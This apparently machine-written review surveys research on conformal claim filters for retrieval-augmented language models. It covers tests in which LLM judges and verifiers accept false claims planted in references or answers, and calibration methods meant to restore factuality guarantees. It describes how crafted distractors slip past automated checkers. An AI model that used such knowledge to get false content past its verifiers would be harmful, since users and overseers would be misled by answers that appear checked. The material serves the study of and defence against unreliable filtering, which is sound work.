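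A language model used as a scorer could rely on its own knowledge and reject a false reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this when told to grade answers by a reference alone. For a set of science questions, they replaced each correct reference answer with a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

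GPT-5 is the better judge for grading an exam because it follows the reference answer closely. In a filter with a contaminated reference, this would be a disadvantage, since GPT-5 would approve nearly every false claim that matched the text. GPT-4o would catch some of those claims, but it would also reject correct references whenever its memorized knowledge was wrong. The references tested were short answers rather than passages, and a prompt that allowed the models to question the reference might produce different results.

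Changing the prompt may not be enough, though. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examined verifiers that check an AI agent's answers against the output of its software tools. The verifiers accepted a set of false answers 90 times out of 90 when that output was misleadingly worded, and 0 times out of 90 when it was clearly worded. In a further test, asking whether an answer was correct, rather than whether the output supported it, made no difference by itself. Supplying the missing facts from outside the misleading output helped somewhat, and making both changes eliminated the errors.

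Bad evidence can also cause a checker to reject true statements. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a language-model judge a plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In a filter, each false alarm could remove a true claim.

None of these systems was a conformal filter, and there seems to be no published test of one with false passages planted in its reference. In theory, the guarantee still holds if false passages are as common in calibration as in use and people label claims by whether they are true. But claims copied from false passages will score as high as well-supported true ones, so the threshold may have to rise until few claims remain. If claims are instead labelled by checking them against the retrieved text, copied errors count as true, and the filter will meet its target while passing them on to users. Conformal-RAG's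 labelling falls between these two methods. GPT-4o is given the correct answer, which should expose a wrong film title, but for details the answer doesn't mention, it has only the retrieved documents and its own memory to check against.

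## March 2026: filters tested with plausible false claims

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published a related experiment that kept the reference accurate and put the false claims into the answer instead. It was part of a wider study of conformal filters in RAG. They first tested the filters under the conditions the guarantee assumes, then broke those conditions in two ways, by calibrating on another model's answers and by replacing true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones.

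### Questions with sound references

The study used three sets of questions, each with a reference that the researchers treat as sufficient and correct.

| Dataset | Questions | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Requests for short biographies of 601 people | The person's Wikipedia page |
| MATH | Competition problems, usually a sample of 1,050 | Background knowledge that gpt-5-nano wrote for each problem |
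| Natural Questions | Real search queries, usually a sample of 1,000 | The dataset's own long answer |

The answering model received the reference with instructions to use nothing else. Then gpt-5-nano split each answer into claims and labelled them true or false. A biography claim counted as true only if the Wikipedia page clearly supported it. For the other two sets, gpt-5-nano could also compare a claim with the known final answer. "True" in this study therefore mostly means "supported by a reliable reference", and a correct biographical detail missing from the Wikipedia page counts as false.

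Because an empty answer counts as a success, Chen and colleagues also report the non-empty rate and the factuality of the non-empty answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, write out how the three are related:

**empirical factuality = (1 − non-empty rate) + non-empty rate × factuality of non-empty answers**

Chen and colleagues also had gpt-5-nano judge whether each filtered answer still contained enough correct information to answer the question. A second version of this measure includes only answers that contained enough before filtering, which separates damage done by the filter from failures of the answering model. The two versions differed most on MATH and Natural Questions, so many of the inadequate answers there were already inadequate before filtering.

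### Empty answers at high targets

At high targets, every scorer kept few of the true claims, and many answers were empty after filtering. Chen and colleagues published these results as graphs, but two later studies give exact figures for similar filters.

In Rehman and Yeh's study, GPT-6 Luna (an OpenAI model) and Llama-3.1-8B searched Wikipedia up to three times per question and chose when to stop. The filter scored claims with the similarity product from Conformal-RAG. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) used biographies written without retrieved text. Three models each wrote a biography, GPT-4o merged them, and the filter scored each claim in the merged version by how well the three originals supported it. The table gives the percentage of answers that kept at least one claim.

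| Answers | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, GPT-6 Luna | 79.3 | 51.4 | 17.2 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5 | 51.2 | 21.0 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-6 Luna | 98.5 | 74.4 | 51.2 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 73.5 | 60.2 |
| Biographies, three models merged | 61 | 40 | 25 |

The much newer GPT-6 Luna did no better than Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Both systems scored claims with the same small embedding model, which may matter more here than the model that writes the answer. The comparison is rough because each model also judged whether its own claims had support.

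Filtering improved the answers that remained. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the share of non-empty answers with full support rose from 65.3% without a filter to 89.1% at the 95% target. But at that target, more than four in five questions got no answer.

The biographies were a harder case. Each had about 41 claims, and Wikipedia supported only 41% of them. At the 90% target, the filter kept 3.1% of the supported claims. A random score also met that target, as the theory predicts, and kept 0.6%. Raters compared filtered and unfiltered biographies without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they found the filtered one more useful in 18% of votes and more trustworthy in only 45%.

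### Small scorers hold their own

Because the scorer determines how much the filter keeps, Chen and colleagues tested many designs, including open language models with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters. Giving the scorer the reference, asking it for a number instead of a yes or no, and averaging five ratings all helped. Asking it to reason step by step or quote its evidence did not consistently help.

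Larger scorers were not reliably better. In the Llama 3 family, bigger models kept more true claims. In the SmolLM2 family, size made no consistent difference, and in the Qwen3 family, larger models sometimes did worse. At a 95% target, filtered answers scored by Qwen3-0.6B were about as likely to contain enough information to answer the question as those scored by Qwen3-32B. The strict target may hide some of the larger model's ability, because a few badly overrated false claims can push the threshold up for any scorer.

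The competitive scorer that needed the least compute was an entailment model with 184 million parameters, which compares a claim with the whole reference. On biographies, it matched or beat the language models. On MATH, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, probably because the reference contains general rules and the checker has to do the calculation itself.

Chen and colleagues report that the entailment model needs less than a hundredth of the computation that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, does. Their estimates for processing 2,000 tokens give a smaller reduction, to about 1/29. The larger reduction is plausible if the language model rates each claim five times, as it did in many of the other tests. Either reduction would help anyone who has to check dozens of claims per answer.

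### Calibrating on another model's answers

In the first robustness test, Chen and colleagues set thresholds for answers by small open models using the 50 GPT-4 answers per dataset that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. For comparison, they also set thresholds using each small model's own answers to 50 questions.

With the borrowed answers, empirical factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The shortfall was large on MATH. When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, some entailment scorers still met the target, but only by removing many true claims. With Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M, the scorers that had looked robust no longer looked so.

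The likely reason for the MATH result is that calibrating on GPT-4's MATH answers, about three-quarters of which had no errors, gives a low threshold. A weaker model makes more mistakes, and a low threshold lets more of them through.

However, the two calibration sets differ in more than the model. GPT-4 answered without a reference, and Mohri and Hashimoto took the first 50 questions of each dataset instead of a random sample. They labelled the claims by hand using Google, whereas gpt-5-nano labelled the claims in the test answers against the reference. A correct claim missing from the reference would therefore count as true in calibration and false in the test, which could push measured factuality below the target even if the two models were equally accurate.

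With only 50 calibration answers, a small shortfall may also be bad luck.

Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should calibrate with the answering model and scorer they will deploy. This is good advice whichever difference caused the failures. But questions can also change after deployment while the model stays the same. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem, called covariate shift, in *COFACT*.

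### Inserting false claims

The second robustness test is closer to a controlled experiment. Chen and colleagues replaced 0, 10, 25 or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with distractor claims written by gpt-5-nano. The calibration answers contained only the model's ordinary mistakes.

The model was told to write one plausible sentence that answered the question but either contradicted the reference or wasn't supported by it, for example because a date or number was slightly wrong. The instructions also listed the model's earlier attempts so that it wouldn't repeat them. One sample distractor names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Another credits the design of the Eiffel Tower to Stephen Sauvestre, while the reference credits Gustave Eiffel. Sauvestre was an architect on the project, so this claim counts as false mainly because it contradicts the reference.

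On biographies with Qwen3-4B, empirical factuality fell sharply as the share of distractors rose, dropping below the target. The same happened with Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B, and on the other two datasets. On MATH, the fall was already steep at 10% distractors, which Chen and colleagues attribute to small changes in numbers being easy to miss. Setting a very high target raised factuality again, but the filter then deleted most of the true claims as well. Adding distractors to the calibration set could also bring factuality back to the target, but this too led to many more empty answers.

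### One survivor is enough

The critical score, or the highest score of any false claim in an answer, explains the fall. Inserting m distractors with scores d₁ to dₘ changes the critical score from r to

**r′ = max(r, d₁, d₂, …, dₘ)**

The new value can't be lower than the old one, so inserting false claims at a fixed threshold can only reduce empirical factuality or leave it unchanged. The size of the drop depends on how often a distractor scores above the threshold.

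In the lighthouse example, a threshold of 0.70 removed every error. Suppose someone replaces the true claim that the lighthouse stands on the north coast with the false claim that it stands on the east coast, and the scorer gives the false claim 0.78. The critical score rises to 0.78, above the threshold, so the false claim survives. The threshold was correct for answers like those in the calibration set, but the replacement has made this answer unlike them.

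A scorer can catch most distractors and still do badly on this measure. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, all true before m distractors are introduced, and a scorer deletes each distractor independently with a probability of 80%. The probability that no distractor survives, as a clean answer requires, is 0.8^m.

| Claims replaced | Number of distractors | Clean answers | Survival chance per distractor that would allow 90% clean answers |
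|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 64% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 5 | 33% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10 | 11% | 1.0% |

The scorer misses about one in five distractors in all three rows, which differ only in the number of distractors per answer. To keep 90% of answers clean with five distractors, it would have to miss only about one in fifty. Longer answers are more likely to let a distractor through. In a biography of 41 claims, replacing a tenth of the claims would add about four distractors, and only 41% of answers would come out clean.

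A steep fall in empirical factuality therefore doesn't prove that the scorers accepted most of the distractors. The share of false claims kept would show directly whether they did. Chen and colleagues define this measure, but their graphs for the distractor test show only factuality and the share of true claims kept.

Real errors are not independent, either. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* stresses that the claims in one answer depend strongly on each other, and Rahali and colleagues calibrate on whole answers for the same reason. If a scorer is too lenient with some answers and strict with others, the surviving errors will cluster in fewer answers. In the extreme case where the filter always keeps or removes all five distractors together, 80% of the answers would be free of distractors, compared with 33% if the errors were independent.

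### How the test compares with ordinary errors

The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this situation, because the distractors are designed to break exchangeability. The experiment measures how much protection remains when exchangeability fails. A developer who calibrates on a system's own answers already has its usual mistakes in the calibration set, however convincing they are. The risk comes from later changes, such as a new retriever that returns more hard distractors and so causes more errors.

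Whether 10, 25 or 50% is a realistic increase depends on the system. In Rehman and Yeh's tests, between 12% and 24% of the claims in unfiltered answers lacked support. Replacing half of the true claims in such answers would be a drastic change, but replacing a tenth would not.

Inserted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish errors that models make unprompted from those that researchers construct. They warn that results on constructed errors may not carry over to natural ones, since a detector may respond to traces of the method used to construct the errors. A claim that flatly contradicts the reference should be easier to catch, but Chen and colleagues also discarded distractors that gpt-5-nano judged unconvincing, which could make the remaining ones harder to catch.

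Some evidence suggests that constructed errors are a fair substitute for real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors only on false statements that a language model had inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers. One of these detectors found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. But 20 cases are few, and the result is about what a detector can learn from inserted errors. It does not show whether those errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

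More importantly, the experiment puts distractors only in the answers, not in the reference, so it does not test the filters on false claims that the retrieved text supports.

### Labels from one small model

The same small model, gpt-5-nano, wrote the distractors, judged whether they were convincing and supplied the truth labels. Other models might rate different errors as convincing. The reference may also support some of the claims that gpt-5-nano labelled false. The vetting instructions include an example of rejecting a supported claim, so vetting should have removed some of these, but it relied on the same model's judgement. Any that remained would make the filters look worse than they are.

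To check gpt-5-nano's labels, Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 biography claims. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The researchers take this as support for using gpt-5-nano as the judge. The result suggests that the model is about as consistent as a person, but also that people find the task hard or the rules unclear. Agreement of this size can arise largely by chance, since two people who each called 80% of claims true at random would agree 68% of the time.

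Rahali and colleagues ran a more informative check, also on 200 biography claims. Their judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with human labels on 85% of the claims. A judge that accepted every claim would have agreed on 86%, because only 28 were unsupported. GPT-5.1 missed 9 of those 28, and the 85% agreement rate implies that it also rejected 21 claims that people accepted.

Those two kinds of mistake push the threshold in opposite directions. If a judge wrongly rejects a true claim with a high score, the answer's critical score rises and the filter becomes stricter. *IntroConformal* (2026) measured this in a claim filter for models that describe images. Flipping 15% of the calibration labels at random raised the abstention rate from 25% to 77%, while the error rate stayed below its limit. Some of the empty answers in Chen and colleagues' results may therefore come from noisy labels rather than weak scorers.

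Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a judge that tends to accept convincing errors lowers the threshold and may then miss the same errors when measuring the result. The agreement rates for gpt-5-nano don't show which kind of mistake it makes more often.

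## Distraction-aware calibration and other ways to reset the threshold

The filters failed the distractor test because their thresholds were set using answers without inserted false claims. To fix this, Chen and colleagues also tried inserting such claims into the calibration answers, a method they call distraction-aware calibration.

### The case for expecting distractors

The conformal guarantee requires only that the calibration answers and the new answers come from the same process, wherever the false claims come from. A developer who expects plausible errors to become more common can make the two sets exchangeable again by adding similar errors to the calibration answers at the same rate. The original proof then applies unchanged, however poor the scorer is.

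The method also requires few new labels if the developer already has a labelled calibration set, because whoever inserts a false claim knows that it is false.

Overestimating the rate is safe as far as errors are concerned, because inserted false claims never lower a critical score. The threshold therefore rises or stays the same. At any target, a filter calibrated with distractors lets through no more false claims than the same filter calibrated without them.

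Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied a similar idea for conformal prediction in general. In their setting, an adversary alters the test inputs and the developer runs a simulated attack on the calibration data. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that include the right answer, moved steadily in one direction as the simulated attack grew stronger. A well-chosen simulated attack also kept coverage within a set tolerance over a range of real attacks, so the developer doesn't have to predict the real attack exactly.

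### Restoring the target

Chen and colleagues replaced 25% of the true claims in the test answers with distractors and tried rates of 10, 25 and 50% in the calibration answers. They used the same three datasets and models as in the first distractor test.

With 10% in calibration, empirical factuality on biographies was still far below the target. Matching the test rate of 25% brought it up to the target. With 50%, the filter met the target but was stricter than necessary.

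When the rate was matched at 25% distractors in both sets, the non-empty rate was much lower than when neither set contained distractors. The drop was steepest on MATH, and many Natural Questions answers were also empty. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the threshold, because the test answers changed too. Replacing a quarter of the true claims leaves fewer good claims to keep, so some answers would probably have become empty even at the old threshold.

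### Nine answers with distractors

The earlier worked example had nine calibration answers and an 80% target, which put the threshold at the eighth-lowest critical score, 0.70. Suppose the developer now inserts distractors into all nine. The new scores are also invented.

| Answer | Critical score before | Highest-scoring distractor | Critical score after | Highest-scoring true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
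| A | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| E | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| G | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| I | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The eighth-lowest critical score is now 0.91, which becomes the new threshold. The old threshold of 0.70 would leave a false claim in five of the nine answers (B, D, F, H and I), while the new one leaves a false claim only in I. If future answers resemble these nine, the filter meets its target again.

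But in six of the nine answers, every true claim scores below 0.91. Five of those answers (B, D, E, F and H) lose all their claims, and answer I keeps only its false one. Eight answers count as successes, although only A, C and G still contain a true claim. Before the distractors were added, all nine kept at least one.

If the scorer had rated every distractor below 0.70, recalibration would have left the threshold at 0.70 and deleted no more true claims, but the original filter would have met its target without it. Recalibration matters only when the scorer rates some distractors highly, and a higher threshold is then likely to delete many true claims.

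Moving the threshold doesn't change how the scorer ranks claims. In answer F, a distractor outranks every true claim, so no threshold can delete the distractor and keep a true claim. Only a better scorer could do that. Qian and Xing found that training the underlying model on attacked examples produced smaller, more informative prediction sets. The equivalent here would be to train the scorer on distractors, which Chen and colleagues did not try.

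### Guessing the rate and the kind

A simple model shows how much a wrong guess costs. Suppose each answer has 20 claims, all true before anyone inserts distractors, and the scorer treats distractors independently. If each calibration answer contains c distractors and each test answer contains m, then

**share of test answers with no false claim = (1 − α)^(m / c)**

The table uses a 90% target and five distractors per test answer, or 25% of the claims. The last column assumes the worst case, in which the scorer can't tell distractors from true claims at all.

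| Distractors per calibration answer | Test answers with no false claim | Non-empty rate in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (10%) | 77% | 65% |
| 5 (25%) | 90% | 34% |
| 10 (50%) | 95% | 19% |

The middle column follows the same pattern as Chen and colleagues' results, and in this model its values don't depend on the scorer. A better scorer keeps more true claims but doesn't make up for underestimating the rate. In the worst case with matched rates, 34% of answers are non-empty and 10% of all answers contain a false claim, so about three in ten non-empty answers contain one.

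Chen and colleagues varied the distractor rate in calibration because nobody knows the true rate in use, but they didn't vary the kind of distractor. The same model wrote the distractors for the calibration and test sets from the same instructions, so the two sets matched more closely than a developer could expect in practice. A developer might calibrate on claims with slightly wrong dates and later face claims copied from a false passage, which would probably score higher. The threshold would then be too low even if the distractor rate were right.

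Scores can also change when the questions and the model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models at different temperatures (how random their output is) and levels of quantization (how coarsely the software stores their weights). Changing these settings after calibration shifted the scores, so tests that used the same settings throughout considerably overstated reliability.

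If a developer labels a sample of recent answers to estimate the rate and kind of errors, those answers would themselves make a better calibration set, because they already contain the right errors in the right proportions. Distraction-aware calibration is therefore most useful for preparing for a change that hasn't happened yet, which is also when the developer knows least about what to insert.

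### Reweighting old answers

Labelling new answers all the time is expensive. *COFACT*, the method of Hu and colleagues, keeps the old labelled answers but changes how much each one counts. If long answers make up 10% of the calibration set but 20% of current answers, each long calibration answer should count twice as much as before. The general rule is

**weight of answer x ∝ p_now(x) / p_calibration(x)**

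where the two p's are the probabilities of seeing such a question and answer now and at calibration. The filter then takes a weighted quantile of the critical scores as its threshold. The new answer also gets a weight, placed at an infinite score, which has the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the original formula.

COFACT estimates these ratios from incoming questions and answers, without labels. It runs several estimators that restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps, and combines them according to their past performance. Estimators that restart often can follow sudden changes, while those that run longer are steadier.

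Hu and colleagues tested COFACT on medical answers that grew gradually longer and biographies of gradually more obscure people. The table gives the results, in per cent, for a 90% target.

| Method | Medical: factuality | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: factuality | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold | 81.1 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Cherian and colleagues' group thresholds | 94.0 | 38.9 | 72.4 | 91.0 |
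| COFACT | 89.5 | 71.5 | 89.6 | 74.8 |

COFACT came closest to the target on both datasets, and the results were similar when the mix of questions switched back and forth. The researchers also used 1,450 real prompts to ChatGPT, calibrating on the earlier half and testing on the later half. COFACT missed the target for about the first 50 steps, then adapted and was close to it after about 150.

Its guarantee covers the average error over the whole run, so the error can be high for a week even if the average for the year is close to the target. The gap between that average and the target shrinks as the calibration set grows and more questions arrive, provided the mix of questions doesn't change too fast.

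None of these tests involved distractors. COFACT assumes that the labels for a given question and answer stay the same, and that the ratio never exceeds some finite limit. The first assumption may hold with distractors, since a sentence that names the wrong birthplace is false whether it appears in calibration or in use. The second is more likely to fail. If the calibration set contains no errors as convincing as the new ones, the ratio for answers with such errors may have no limit, and there are no suitable calibration examples to reweight.

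COFACT's estimator works from features of the question and answer, and two biographies of the same person can have nearly the same features when one has the wrong birthplace. COFACT would then give the calibration answers almost the same weights as before and leave the threshold where it was. A feature that reliably separated the two biographies would itself be a good scorer.

### Learning from mistakes

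If someone checks answers soon after the system produces them, the filter can adjust to errors whatever their cause. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes the filter stricter after a failure and slightly more lenient after a success. In principle, it would respond to errors caused by distractors as it does to any others.

Hu and colleagues included this method in their comparison although, unlike COFACT, it needs the true labels immediately. With its inventors' recommended step size, it reached 97% to 98% factuality on the medical questions but kept only 19% to 27% of the claims. A step one-fifth as large gave about 91% factuality and kept 61% to 65% of the claims. The right step size evidently depends on the data, so a developer has to find it.

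*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several methods on a harsher problem, with 16 streams of medical and arithmetic questions in deliberately difficult orders. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded its error limit at some point in 15 streams, and a baseline called ConfFact did so in seven. The study's own method never exceeded the limit, but in nine streams it never acted on any answer, which shows how easily a strict guarantee can lead a method to refuse to answer. The streams only reordered existing questions, so the test provides little evidence about newly convincing errors.

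### Thresholds that vary with the question

When a system returns a set of possible answers, a single threshold can be too strict for hard questions and too loose for easy ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) addresses this with a method called Conditional Factuality Control. The method samples several complete answers, has a verifier rate them, and returns those that pass a threshold, rather than deleting claims from an answer. It guarantees that the returned set contains at least one correct answer with a chosen probability.

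A regression like the one in Cherian and colleagues' filter sets the threshold based on features of the question. Harder questions get a looser threshold, so more candidates pass and a correct one is more likely to be among them.

On grade-school arithmetic with a 95% target, a single threshold returned an average of 4.73 of the five candidate answers. In the worst of five difficulty groups, the set contained a correct answer only 79.9% of the time. Conditional Factuality Control raised that figure to 88.5%, still short of the target, while returning an average of 2.35 candidates. Ye and colleagues, who presented the work at the computer-vision conference CVPR, also tested the method on image captions.

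They didn't test distractors, and a convincing false answer would affect a set of answers differently than it would affect a claim filter. A set with one correct answer and four wrong ones satisfies the guarantee. Adding false candidates can't remove a correct one, but it can leave the user with more wrong answers to sort through.

The guarantee could also fail. In the arithmetic test, the method treated a question as harder when the verifier gave its candidate answers lower ratings on average. If the verifier rated false candidates highly, a hard question would look easy, and the method would tighten the threshold when it should loosen it. A correct answer with a mediocre rating might then be excluded. Like the group guarantees of 2024, this guarantee assumes exchangeability, which varying the threshold does not restore.

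### Limiting the share of false claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter is meant to produce answers with no false claims. *CiteGuard* instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of retained claims that are unsupported.

It starts by assuming that each claim is unsupported and asks how surprising the claim's score would be if that were so. The usual conformal measure of surprise is

**p = (1 + number of unsupported calibration claims that score at least as high) / (n + 1)**

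where n is the number of unsupported calibration claims. With 99 of them, a new claim that outscores all but one gets p = 0.02. CiteGuard then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries. This sorts the M claims under test from the lowest p to the highest, finds the last one in position j whose p is no more than jα/M, and keeps everything up to that point. CiteGuard can also use the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which is stricter but allows for any dependence between the claims.

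This limit tolerates distractors better because it is less strict. Suppose an answer has 15 true claims and five distractors, and the scorer keeps 80% of the true claims and 20% of the distractors. On average, 12 true claims and one distractor survive, so about 8% of the kept claims are false, which meets a 10% limit. But if the scorer's mistakes are independent, about two-thirds of such answers contain at least one false claim. This may be acceptable in a long research summary, but a low average is little help to a patient who reads a wrong dose.

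CiteGuard's abstract reports results on Natural Questions and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, but does not mention inserted distractors. The guarantee again assumes exchangeability, so if new false claims look more convincing than the unsupported claims in the calibration set, they get lower p-values than they should, and the share of errors can exceed the limit.

### Bounds for contaminated data

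Some conformal methods allow for a departure from exchangeability, provided the developer can say how large it might be. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a general bound:

**P(error) ≤ α + Σ wᵢ · dᵢ**

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration example i, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of all the scores changes if that example and the new one swap places. It ranges from 0, if the swap makes no difference, to 1. If distractors raise most of the new critical scores well above the old ones, the dᵢ values are large and the bound may allow almost any error rate.

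Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift with two numbers. A share ρ of cases may change in any way at all, and the scores of the rest may move by up to ε. *When Environments Shift* (2026) writes out the resulting threshold, which in the notation used here is

**robust threshold = Quantile at level (1 − α + ρ) + ε**

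With the original nine calibration answers and an 80% target, allowing up to 10% of new answers to change arbitrarily raises the level from 80% to 90%. The threshold then moves from the eighth score, 0.70, to the ninth, 0.93. If the critical scores of the other answers may also rise by 0.05, the threshold becomes 0.98. If ρ, the share of answers that may change arbitrarily, is 20%, the level reaches 100% and the filter has to delete everything. The method can never tolerate arbitrary changes in a larger share of answers than the error rate it already permits.

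Chen and colleagues' experiment is far outside that range. They replaced 10% or more of the claims, but the bound counts whole answers, and when the answers are long biographies, even a 10% rate changes nearly all of them. The developer could leave ρ at zero and allow for larger changes in the scores, but a distractor can raise a critical score substantially, as in answer B of the worked example, where it rose from 0.10 to 0.88. Allowing for a rise of 0.78 would move the threshold from 0.70 to 1.48, which is above any possible score, so the guarantee would hold but every answer would be empty.

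The opposite problem occurs when a developer calibrates for distractors that don't appear in use. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, studied a calibration set that mixes clean and contaminated examples. The usual guarantee holds for new examples from the same mixture, but not necessarily for clean ones alone. If the target error rate is α and a share δ of the calibration examples is contaminated, the error rate on clean examples could be as high as α/(1 − δ), because all the errors could fall on clean examples. If α is 10% and a quarter of the examples are contaminated, that is 13.3%. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) cites the standard correction, which is to calibrate with α(1 − δ) instead of α, or 7.5% here.

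That correction should be unnecessary for distractors. Clarkson and colleagues show that if contamination tends to raise the scores, clean examples still meet the target, but the prediction sets are larger. For a filter, this means deleting more claims, and collecting more calibration data may not eliminate the extra deletions. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* studies numerical predictions and separates the effect on interval length into a sampling part, which shrinks as the calibration set grows, and a part proportional to the contaminated share, which does not.

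Robust conformal prediction maintains its guarantee under the worst possible change to an input, as long as the change stays within a fixed limit (*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, 2025). This makes sense for photographs, because altering a few pixels doesn't turn a fox squirrel into another animal. In text, however, even a tiny edit can make a true claim false, such as changing one digit in "It dates from 1871". A scorer that gave both versions nearly the same score would be robust in this sense, but it wouldn't help distinguish the true claim from the false one.

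## 2026: defences that act before the filter

Recalibrating a filter changes its threshold, but the filter still checks claims against whatever the retriever found, including any false passages. Several groups have therefore tried to deal with bad passages before the model finishes its answer. Amiraz and colleagues did this in 2025 by training the model on hard distractors. Newer methods train the model to state its doubts, screen the passages before the model reads them, or use agreement among passages to find the bad ones.

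### Training a model to report doubt

A model that has read conflicting passages could at least warn the user. Liu and colleagues tested this on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, asking each for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. They measured the match between confidence and accuracy by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

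**ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|**

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the point above which calibration is unsatisfactory. When given passages from an ordinary search, all four models had an average ECE above 0.4 across four sets of questions.

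To find out why, the researchers gave the models a gold passage, either alone or with two passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the average ECE of two of the models. The ranges cover the three possible positions of the gold passage.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gold and two related | 0.14–0.15 | 0.13–0.14 |
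| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.45–0.53 | 0.46–0.51 |

Counterfactual passages did by far the most damage. When they were present, the models gave many more wrong answers, but their average confidence barely changed. Related and irrelevant passages had a smaller but odder effect, raising average confidence. The models seem to have treated extra text as extra evidence, even when it was irrelevant to the question. When Llama received only counterfactual passages, its ECE reached 0.78, and it tended to be slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

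Liu and colleagues' method, NOVA, trains a model to follow three rules. If passages contradict one another, the model should ignore them and answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without them. Irrelevant passages should not change its answer or its confidence. If no passage helps, the model should also answer from memory.

The training examples came from the models themselves. Each model wrote 16 responses per question, 96,000 in total, in which it classified every passage and then applied the rules. A program discarded responses that misjudged the passages, which eliminated more than half of the readable ones for every model. Among the rest, it chose the response to each question with the lowest Brier score:

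**Brier score = (confidence − correctness)²**

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 100% confidence and a wrong answer with 0% confidence both get a perfect score of 0, so the training set could include wrong answers as long as the model gave them low confidence. After balancing, 1,945 examples remained for fine-tuning.

The table compares NOVA with simpler methods, averaged over the four models and four question sets.

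| Method | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 |
| Prompt that states the three rules | 0.350 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and confidences, without the reasoning | 0.406 |
| NOVA | 0.296 |

The improvement that the paper reports as 10.9% is a drop of 0.109 in ECE, or about 27% of the original error. None of the four models reached an ECE below 0.25. Putting the rules in the prompt, which requires no training, produced about half of the improvement. Fine-tuning without the reasoning made no difference on average, so the models probably learned something from assessing the passages.

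NOVA did even better with real search results, where mean ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.32 with keyword search and from 0.49 to 0.30 with a dense retriever. This is reassuring because the training passages were synthetic.

A model can reduce its ECE by lowering its confidence in every answer, so it also matters whether it assigns higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.66 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points in three models but fell by about 5 in Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest improvement in calibration.

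NOVA needs access to the model's weights, and its answers take longer to generate because the model discusses each passage first. It also gives a single confidence figure for each short answer, whereas a biography with 40 claims would need one for each claim. Liu and colleagues leave long answers to later work.

### Falling back on memory

The rule about conflicting passages is the most debatable part of NOVA. One of the paper's examples is a question about the home planet of Maggie's alien father in an episode of *The Simpsons*. The gold passage gives the correct answer, Rigel VII, and two counterfactual passages give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After training, it detected the contradiction, disregarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime", which appears in none of them, with 10% confidence.

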